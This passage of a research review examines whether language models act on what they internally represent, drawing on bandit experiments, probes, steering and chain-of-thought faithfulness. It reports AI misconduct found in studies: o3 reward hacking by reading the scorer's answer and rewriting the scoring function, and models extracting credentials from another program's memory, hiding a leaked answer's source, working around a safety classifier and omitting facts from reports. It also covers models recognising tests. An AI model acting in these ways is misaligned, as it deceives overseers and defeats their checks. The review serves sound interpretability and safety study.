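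In a separate experiment, the researchers had Gemma 2 27B try all ten buttons at the start, and it earned almost as much as the UCB rule. The model could therefore use the rewards it had seen, but it was bad at choosing buttons it had no information about. With ordinary instructions to reason and maximise reward, it tried only about 6.5 of the ten buttons in 50 presses. Without written reasoning, it tried about 2.5, so the reasoning did affect its choices.

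Following UCB isn't always the best way to earn rewards in a short game. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, trying each button once uses 40% of the presses. Gemma 2 27B lost less reward than UCB in that setting, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the limited length of the game. In the main test, the model had been told to follow UCB, so a greedy choice was a failure to follow instructions, but not necessarily a failure to act on knowledge of which button would earn the most.

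These results are consistent with Gemma doing the calculation when asked, without basing its choice on the result. Similarly, a person asked to work out the expected return on a lottery ticket may get it right and still buy the ticket. We would normally say that this person knew the odds, because they could repeat the result and use it elsewhere, but nobody tested whether Gemma could do so.

### Similar tests on other models

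*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons and a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and got a quite different result. The model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps, and it pressed the right button in 41.6% of those. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. This model mostly failed at the calculation, so it rarely had a correct answer to act on.

Greedy choices can also result from bad arithmetic. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models to imitate UCB and found that they often miscalculated the logarithm. When one model didn't follow the version of the rule in its own reasoning, it made the greedy choice more than 86% of the time. Someone who saw only its choices might conclude that it had ignored a correct calculation.

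*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in two bandit games. In a game with two buttons and fixed average rewards, models that reasoned before choosing explored about as deliberately as people did. In a game with four buttons whose average rewards drifted over 300 presses, they explored less effectively than people. Turning on reasoning increased deliberate exploration in both games, which again suggests that written reasoning can change what a model does.

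In the most informative later study, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing laboratory experiments. Each model saw the results so far and proposed the next batch of experiments, such as new combinations of chemicals. As in the bandit game, it had to balance promising options against ones that would provide more information. Another language model read the reasoning and identified which options the reasoning favoured and how strongly it favoured exploring.

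The models mentioned exploration in their written reasoning 92% of the time, and they usually did what they had written. They chose about three quarters of the options they had proposed to explore and about 15% of those they had proposed to avoid. The beliefs extracted from the text correlated with the choices at 0.76. This may be partly because the text often contained the final choices, though the extracted beliefs also gave substantial weight to options the models did not choose.

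Yet the models explored very little. They chose experiments close to those already listed in the prompt, and a stronger stated intention to explore did not make their choices more novel. Telling them to consider uncertainty made no difference. Akke and colleagues call this a competence gap, meaning that the models act on their intention to explore but can't identify informative experiments. When the researchers hid the earlier results and gave the models a statistical tool instead, the choices matched the stated intention better. Some of that improvement may have come from the tool, since it recommended candidate experiments.

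One case looks more like the bandit result. The best option in one chemical dataset was a rarely studied molecule, which GPT-5.4 sometimes described as potentially valuable to explore. GPT-5.4 chose the molecule in only 41% of the rounds in which it mentioned it, while three of the other models did so in 64% to 95%. But GPT-5.4 had also described the molecule as unknown and risky, so its reasoning contained an argument against choosing it. When the researchers replaced all the chemical names with unrelated words, the share of GPT-5.4's selections that included the best option rose from 5.6% to 48.5%. The familiar names of other molecules seem to have influenced the choice more than anything the model wrote about this one.

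These experiments are too different from the bandit game to show that newer models would pass it. They do show that a model can give sensible-sounding reasoning and choose poorly even when it acts as it intended.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

A model's written reasoning may have little to do with what it does. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models misleading cues, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models often changed their answers to match and wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention the cue. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and on some tasks the models gave the same answer anyway. Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints into test questions for models trained to reason. When the models used a hint, the rate at which they disclosed it was often below 20%.

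Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in hidden states before the model had written any reasoning. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of two-option question. At the last token of the prompt, they took the difference between the average hidden states for the two final answers and used it as a probe. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

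| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a historical statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

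The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were all five results for logic and one for sports. On logic, reasoning helped most of the models considerably, so it makes sense that the answer was harder to predict in advance.

The probe predicted the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 87% of the time on anachronisms, so a probe that perfectly detected the correct answer, and nothing else, would predict the model's answers with an AUROC of about 0.87. The probe's actual AUROC was 1.000 after rounding.

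It is less clear that the model had already decided. Without reasoning, it was right only 75.2% of the time on this task. Reasoning must therefore have changed at least 12% of its answers, yet the probe predicted the answers after reasoning almost perfectly. The hidden state may have contained the eventual answer in a form that the model did not use when it answered at once, or the probe may have detected a feature of the question that predicted how the reasoning would go. A badly placed threshold in the immediate answers could also produce this pattern. An answer can be predictable before the model has decided on it, just as you can predict what a colleague will conclude from a report before they read it.

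Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed, so the reasoning was often unnecessary. When they instead replaced it with reasoning that supported the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, where reasoning had contributed least to accuracy. A model may therefore follow altered reasoning even when it doesn't need reasoning to reach its answer.

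Finally, the researchers steered the models along the probe's direction while the models were writing. This often reversed the answer, and more often than steering in random directions did. Random steering also reversed many answers, at a rate that levelled off near 50%, as expected if a disrupted model guesses between two options. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have raised the score of one answer directly. With a model trained to reason, the researchers had some success predicting answers but little success changing them.

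In one case where steering reversed the answer, the unsteered model correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible, while the steered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other reversed cases, the steered model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them, much as Gemma did when it wrote that untried buttons had infinite values and green had the highest.

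Cox and colleagues interpret the false premises as a sign that the model had already reached its answer and made them up to support it. But they also suggest that the probe's direction represents general concepts such as plausibility. If so, steering might have changed what the model computed about Messi, in which case the text would accurately reflect a false belief. The cases with true premises are better evidence that something other than the written argument determined the answer, although steering that acted directly on the answer's tokens would also explain them.

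### Reasoning that continues after the answer is clear

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They stopped the reasoning at many points and predicted the final answer in three ways. They used a probe that combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far, made the model answer immediately, and had another language model, the monitor, read the text and report which answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

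On relatively easy exam questions, the probe and the immediate answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could name an answer. On harder, graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The researchers compared how quickly the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose. A difference near zero in those rates means the two improved at about the same pace.

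| | Easier exam questions | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

They call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in the final answer was already above 90%, and it stayed there while the model went through all four options three times. In another example, by contrast, the model noted while working on a Python programming question that version 3 behaves differently from version 2, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point as the text.

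The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for gpt-oss-120b. Comparing the probe with the monitor is also somewhat unfair, because the probe always had to choose one of four answers, while the monitor could report that the text had not reached one. Even a candid writer who strongly suspected the answer was B would not usually say so in the first sentence, so we should expect some delay.

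Stopping the reasoning early gives better evidence that much of the text was unnecessary. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy on the exam questions and saved 68% of the tokens. The omitted text may still have served a purpose, such as checking the answer or explaining it to a reader, but it rarely changed the answer.

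A sentence such as "wait, that's wrong" seems to be some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but it is a poor guide to when the model's answer changed. On the exam questions, Boppana and colleagues found reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in other responses. Whether these moments coincided with shifts in the probe's prediction varied between models and datasets.

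### What missing reasoning leaves open

In these experiments, a model's text often left out something that affected its answer, or included an answer long after it was decodable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

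If the hospital's model approves warfarin and aspirin together without mentioning bleeding, the developer can't conclude that the model lacked the information. The model would write the same text whether it had given the risk too little weight or had computed nothing about it.

### When a written statement is good evidence

A written statement can misrepresent why a model acted and still show what information the model had. Once the model has written that the two drugs cause bleeding, it processes that sentence when it gives its verdict, just as if the doctor had typed it. The information is then available to the model, even if the verdict was already settled. It remains uncertain whether the statement reflects anything the model can compute about these particular drugs, and whether the verdict depends on the statement.

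A specific statement is better evidence of what a model knew than a general one. Suppose 10% of prescriptions are dangerous, and the model writes "check for interactions" on 80% of the dangerous ones and 70% of the safe ones. A prescription with this comment has an 11% chance of being dangerous, barely above the 10% base rate. If the model instead warns of bleeding on 60% of the dangerous prescriptions and 2% of the safe ones, a prescription with that warning has a 77% chance of being dangerous. It is easy to count how often the model writes the same sentence where it would be wrong, and doing so guards against mistaking a stock phrase for evidence of knowledge.

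The statement should also recur when someone rephrases the question. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models systematically favored "yes" or "no", sometimes giving the same answer to both questions, and wrote reasoning to justify it. Each justification might look like knowledge on its own, but the two can't both be right. The hospital could list the drugs in the opposite order, use brand names, or ask which drugs a patient on warfarin should avoid. If the bleeding risk appears every time, the model is unlikely to have invented it to suit one answer.

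Finally, editing the statement should change what the model does. The edit should alter a premise and let the model draw the conclusion. The sentences Okcu and colleagues inserted in the grid world do not meet this condition because they named the move. In the hospital, the engineer could replace "aspirin increases the bleeding risk" with "aspirin does not affect the bleeding risk" and check whether the margin between "approve" and "reject" grows.

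Editing a model's reasoning is not enough to show what the model knew, because models also follow false reasoning that someone else has written, as they did on the anachronism questions. An edit that changes the model's action shows that the model uses the sentence, whoever wrote it. If the action stays the same, the model may just be getting the same information from the prescription. The evidence for knowledge is strongest when the model makes the statement without prompting, makes it consistently in different contexts, and acts differently when the statement is edited. The same checks are needed when a model admits that an action breaks a rule.

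Gemma's calculations in the bandit game were specific, but Schmied and colleagues did not test them in the other two ways. Researchers could stop the text after the list of values and ask Gemma which button has the highest value. If it named an untried button and then pressed green, the claim that it knew better would be much more convincing. They could also replace the infinite values with low ones. If Gemma then pressed untried buttons as often as before, its calculation had probably not been a reason for its choices.

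## Do models recognise harmful or forbidden actions that they carry out?

The claim that a model knew better implies the most blame when the model did something harmful or forbidden. Developers and researchers have reported that a model recognised a request as harmful and complied anyway, or recognised its own action as cheating and went ahead. Some of the evidence is stronger than a probe's accuracy, because researchers changed the model's representations and observed how its behaviour changed.

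### Judging harm and refusing

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether a model represents the harm in a request separately from its decision to refuse. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's reply. Fixed formatting tokens separate the two positions, and the model has read the whole request by both.

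At each point, they averaged the hidden states for harmful requests the model refused and for harmless requests it accepted. These two groups differ in both harm and behaviour, so comparing them can't show which of the two the hidden states reflect, but the model's mistakes can. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the other harmful requests, but just before the reply they were closer to the other accepted ones. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the same shift from grouping by harm to grouping by behaviour.

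The researchers then calculated a direction for harmfulness from the earlier token and a direction for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. As with the probes for tool use, different directions alone don't prove that the model treats harmfulness and refusal separately.

Steering provides better evidence. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked the models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical result for a harmless request, such as one about making a cake.

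| Direction added | Reply to the request | Could the request cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses | "No" |

The harmfulness direction made the model refuse in one case and answer "Certainly" in the other, which a direction that only raised the score of refusal words could not do. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, because it shows that the model uses the information to judge harm. The refusal direction made the model refuse a request without making it judge the request harmful.

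The "No" in the last row is less informative than it looks. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a harmful request, the model correctly answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". Adding the direction seems to make words of refusal more likely whatever the question, so it would probably have kept the answer about the cake at "No" even if it had also affected the model's judgement a little. A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* made a related objection on LessWrong, where the researchers had posted a summary, that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers accepted that the direction may produce refusal words in a shallow way.

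Steering towards harmfulness changed refusals as well as judgements, so the model normally uses this information for both. When it accepts a request that it represents as harmful, something else must outweigh or block the effect on refusal. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in some requests designed to get around a model's training, where the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal stayed strong. They also found that further training to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

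This comes close to showing that a model knew a request was harmful and complied anyway. But the evidence for the accepted requests is a correlation: their hidden states resembled those of other harmful requests. The evidence would be more convincing if the model complied with a request and also answered "Certainly" when asked whether that request could cause harm.

### When the harm signal fails too

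Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which checks whether a model's hidden states for a request are closer to the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones. On one type of disguised request to Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's trained classifier for unsafe content.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested the alarm on 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They first used requests that one model refused and another answered to confirm that the signal at the end of the request mostly reflects the request and not the model's decision. If the two models' harm signals gave every request the same score, and those scores predicted model A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.70, they would predict model B's with an AUROC of 0.30, because B refused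 exactly the requests that A answered. The two AUROCs would then add up to 1. A higher total would mean that each model's signal follows its own decisions.

The total exceeded 1 by only 0.04 at the end of the request, but by 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, the excess was 0.45 when the researchers used each model's probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word. A harm signal shared by many models could still come from the wording of the request, so the researchers compared it with classifiers given only the text.

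They tested these on 2,248 existing requests, reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless or harmless ones looked harmful. Every classifier in the table except Llama Guard 3 was trained on the same 4,000 labelled examples. The last column shows the share of harmful requests each classifier caught when it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused.

| | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
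|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Text classifier based on word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Text classifier based on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | | 32.1% |

The hidden states were hardly more useful than a good numerical summary of the text, except on harmful requests with a persuasive framing. On those requests, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's, and the probe did better in all 15 models. This suggests that the models had computed something about harm that the text classifier missed.

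Llama Guard 3 also ranked these persuasive requests better than the original Latent Guard did, in every model. This conflicts with the 75% and 17.8% reported earlier, but those figures were accuracies at a fixed threshold on a different set of requests. A badly placed threshold might explain some of the difference.

The most important result for questions of blame is how often the harm signal missed reworded requests. When a model complies with such a request and its harm signal is also weak, there is little reason to say that it recognised the harm. Mishra and colleagues cite a study by Ball and colleagues (2026), which found that effective attacks suppress the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues' finding that the signal stays strong therefore applies to only some failures.

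Latent Guard appeared to do better with signals from just before the reply, where it caught 44% of the harmful requests, more than the models refused. But at this point it mostly detects the model's decision, and the researchers had counted refusals by searching for standard phrases. When they checked 135 replies to harmful requests that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. A model reported to have recognised harm and complied may therefore not have complied.

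### Asking a model after it has cheated

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, described many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), mostly involving OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and the scoring code would time it and compare its output with a correct answer. Its program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

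METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted, so it does not answer "no" every time it is asked. METR concludes that o3 often seems perfectly aware that it is cheating.

One thing o3 might have known when it cheated is what its program did. In a code comment, o3 wrote that the program would return the scorer's answer if the program could find it, so this information was available while o3 was writing. OpenAI also ran a classifier written by METR on o3's hidden reasoning for 2,752 past queries. METR read the cases that the classifier rated most suspicious and found reasoning about the exploits, much like the explanations in o3's visible output.

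The other is that the user would object. The ten answers of "no" are evidence that o3 could work this out when asked, but o3 gave them after writing the plan, when it could read the plan. As with the questions about rotten food in NetHack, asking may have raised the issue for the first time, so the answers don't show that o3 had recognised the problem when it wrote the plan.

METR could test this further by showing the same plan to a model that had not written it. If that model also answered "no" every time, the answers would reflect what any competent reader can see in the plan and would be little evidence of o3's state when it wrote the plan. Researchers could also pause o3 just before it starts to write the exploit, ask one copy what the user wants, and let another copy continue undisturbed. That would at least measure what o3 could work out before it cheated.

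METR's experiment with instructions is better evidence. The researchers tested versions of one task's prompt that told o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, running each 20 times. These instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* reports that o3 also often cheated in separate tests despite instructions not to.

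In these runs, o3 had the rule in its prompt before it acted, so there is no need to infer that the information was available. However, o3 may not have classified its plan as cheating. METR suggests that models may treat some tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. It also notes that even the version about scientific research was somewhat contrived, and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

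### Internal signs of breaking a rule

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has looked for evidence in a model's hidden states while it acts. It publishes some of the results in system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes several cases in which early versions of the model broke rules or took risks to finish a task.

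The researchers used sparse autoencoder features, which they labelled by looking at the text that activated them. They also trained a version of the model, called an activation verbaliser, to describe a single hidden state in words. Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can make up details, and the company gives more weight to a concept that appears repeatedly.

In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the necessary credentials, so it tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during this process and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading the memory. A natural interpretation is that the model knew the action was risky and did it anyway.

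Anthropic tested the feature by steering. Suppressing it made the model stop considering the search for credentials and try to do the task by ordinary means. If the feature were a warning that the model ignored, suppressing it should have made the search more likely. Strengthening the feature also made the search less frequent, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and something negative about it. Weak activation may make the idea of the action more available to the model, while strong activation may trigger a refusal. This fits the results, although they come from one transcript that the researchers continued many times. If so, an active "unsafe" feature is weak evidence that the model disapproved of what it was doing. In some other cases, moderately strengthening a feature made the bad action more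 common. Anthropic writes that its tools gave no clear evidence that the model knew the search was explicitly wrong.

Another case is more convincing, mainly because of what the model did. The model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It accidentally wrote too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing its source. It also made the range of uncertainty around the number wider than necessary, after reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

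A model that had not registered the leak would have had no reason to do this. As with the predictor that correctly forecast a faked camera picture, the output would be hard to explain unless the system had used the information. The internal readings mostly help with timing. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it came across the answer by accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, though by then anyone reading the transcript might have thought of cheating too.

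The summary of the evidence doesn't always match the hidden states so well. In a third case, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a setting that would bypass permission checks. The model agreed that the block was right, then wrote a version that left the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and policy violation were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic's detailed analysis concludes that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong. In the summary of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which appears to include the same case, Anthropic writes that these versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive". The detailed analysis doesn't support that strong a conclusion for this case.

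Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 similarly states that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly for a user. In one example, a coding task's reference solution was still in the project's history. The model used it and did not mention this in its final report to the user. A verbaliser's description suggested that the model was making its choice look like good engineering. But nothing in the task prohibited using the solution, so the omission from the report is the clearer fault.

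Another example shows why such descriptions need checking. The model stopped after one attempt at a search that the user had asked to be exhaustive. The verbaliser described the model as running out of tokens, but a counter in the prompt showed that 2.43 million remained. Anthropic concludes that the model mistakenly believed it was near its limit. The description may instead be false, and the model may have had no such belief. Researchers could test this by suppressing whatever the verbaliser was reading and checking whether the model then kept searching.

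Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model sometimes overstated what the user had authorised, but this alone doesn't show whether it was covering for itself or had misread the user.

### Recognising a test

Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, a system was about to dispense warfarin at ten times the normal dose with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the evaluation would be. It decided to alert someone but not to intervene. This result therefore doesn't show whether the model would respond the same way to a real prescription.

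This concern arose on a larger scale with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for fake or suspicious content became active when the model read emails designed to elicit blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it behaved worse.

Anthropic still considered Sonnet 4.5 its most aligned model at the time. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested, Fortune (2025) reported. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that this awareness was not the main cause, because the model had also improved in situations where it could not have told a test from real use. A reader replied under *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System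 Card and Alignment* that this is weak evidence, because a model with hidden aims would usually do best to misbehave only very rarely, when it was very confident.

Anthropic's later experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview had better controls. The researchers made three directions from pairs of similar prompts, in which only one prompt was about being tested, being monitored, or behaving differently when watched. They suppressed each direction during simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. As a control, they suppressed directions made from pairs unrelated to these topics, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

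Suppressing the three directions made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests, while deception changed little. Even with the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models did without steering. Anthropic concludes that awareness of tests has a limited effect on the model's behaviour.

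The result is good evidence that the model uses whatever these directions represent. It is less certain that they represent "this is a test". They may also represent a more general suspicion, and a less suspicious model would probably comply with more harmful requests whether or not it thought they were real. Using directions about trains as a control can't rule this out. A better control would be a direction for distrusting the user that has nothing to do with tests.

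Anthropic's tools also found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in the simulated conversations, mostly where the text didn't mention a test. The figure was about 0.3% in real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, so the verbaliser does not report test awareness indiscriminately. But a separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, and Anthropic notes that false readings might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

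Anthropic studied a related kind of awareness in a version of Mythos 5, where a model in training represents that something will grade its work. Suppressing this awareness made the model less likely to advertise its own good conduct, flag minor decisions as judgement calls or declare that it had followed instructions. It also lowered the model's scores from the graders. The researchers saw little change in the substance of the work and no serious increase in misbehaviour.

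They then edited some training prompts to look more like real use. The same habits became less common, but signs of grader awareness decreased only modestly. The habits must therefore depend partly on other features of the prompts, and a model sometimes shows off its good conduct for reasons other than having recognised a grader.

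## What would a model have to do to count as knowing?

Suppose the model approved a prescription for warfarin with aspirin, although a probe can decode the danger from its hidden states. When the engineer asks directly about the combination in a separate conversation, the model's answer is that the two drugs together can cause severe bleeding, and the answer is the same when the question uses their brand names. Removing the information about the danger from the prescription's hidden states changes the answer to the direct question but not the margin in favour of approval.

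People who accept all these results could still disagree about whether the model knew the combination was dangerous, because they mean different things by "know". Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several standards for knowledge and belief in models, and the answer in this case depends on which standard is used.

### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that hidden states represent a property of the input:

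1. **Information:** The hidden states carry information about the property. To test this, researchers train a probe and check that it works on new cases.
2. **Use:** The model uses the information to perform its task. To test this, researchers remove the information, leave other properties unchanged and check whether the output gets worse.
3. **Misrepresentation:** The hidden states can get the property wrong. To test this, researchers correct the information in a case where the model made a mistake and check whether the output improves.

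Harding imagines that BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If editing the hidden states to represent "waltzes" as a noun makes BERT accept the sentence, the misrepresentation explains the mistake.

The third test separates two failures that produce the same verdict. If the hospital's model represented the two drugs as safe together, it was wrong about the drugs, and correcting the representation should make it reject the prescription. If it already represented them as dangerous, the representation needs no correction, and the mistake arose somewhere between the representation and the verdict. Only this second kind of failure could be a case of knowing without acting.

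*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the third criterion is unnecessary for deciding whether something is a representation. That may be right, but testing for it is still useful for finding out what went wrong.

Whether information meets Harding's second criterion depends on the task. In the engineer's case, the information about the danger meets it for the task of answering the question but not for the task of approving the prescription. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation. They apply to parts of a model and don't settle whether the model as a whole believes anything.

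### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) address belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for something inside a model that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four requirements, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

| Requirement | What it means | A test for the hospital's model |
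|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs that researchers read from the model are mostly true, on questions where it should have true beliefs | Read its beliefs about 100 textbook drug interactions and count the correct ones |
| Coherence | The beliefs fit together logically and don't depend on wording | Compare "warfarin and aspirin are safe together" with the same sentence in reverse order, and with "are not safe together" |
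| Uniformity | One way of reading beliefs works across subjects | Train a probe on statements about bleeding and test it on statements about heart rhythm |
| Use | The model tends to use the beliefs when deciding what to write | Change the representation of a true statement to false and check whether the model's advice gets worse |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have plenty of false beliefs. They want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do that better than false ones. They compare interpreting a model to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and only later work out where the speaker is mistaken.

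They illustrate use with an imagined model that advises someone who wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers edit the hidden states so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that belief. Such tests are harder when the model's aims are unclear, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would use them differently.

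Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a condition for belief. A model might store beliefs about bleeding and heart rhythm in different forms and act sensibly on both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, and include uniformity mainly because without it researchers could not read a model's beliefs on new subjects.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier shown why accuracy is not enough in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B. The original statements contained almost no negations, so they tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true. The ranges cover three layers of the model.

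| | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after more training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The additional training included the ordinary versions of the test sentences and hundreds of negated sentences about the other subject. Even then, the probes did little better than guessing.

If a probe labels both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, its output is incoherent and can't be the model's belief about the earth. But the model itself may have judged both sentences correctly. The probe's 37% accuracy on negated sentences is also well below chance, and reversing every label would have given 63%, so the hidden states did contain information about whether those sentences were true.

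Levinstein and Herrmann also tried the method of Burns and colleagues, which looks for consistency between a statement and its opposite without being given the correct answers. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect which sentence contained a negation. This meets the consistency requirement because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation.

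*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation for the backwards readings. In several models, true and false statements differ along two directions, one that is the same for all statements and one that reverses when the statement is negated. In a simplified example, each hidden state is two numbers. For the two ordinary statements below, the change from the false hidden state to the true one points along (1, 2), so a simple probe adds the first number to twice the second.

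| Statement | Correct label | Hidden state | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain | false | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | true | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong. If it had been trained on all four statements, the differences in the second number would have cancelled out, and a probe using only the first number would get all four right. A probe built on this idea was 94% accurate on simple statements, according to an Alignment Forum summary of *Truth is Universal*. It also detected 95% of lies in more realistic conversations, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

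Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed more of the failure to the model. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six subjects and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six subjects for Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass by scoring just above chance. Their explanation is also compatible with the two directions, since the direction that works for all statements may be more prominent in more capable models.

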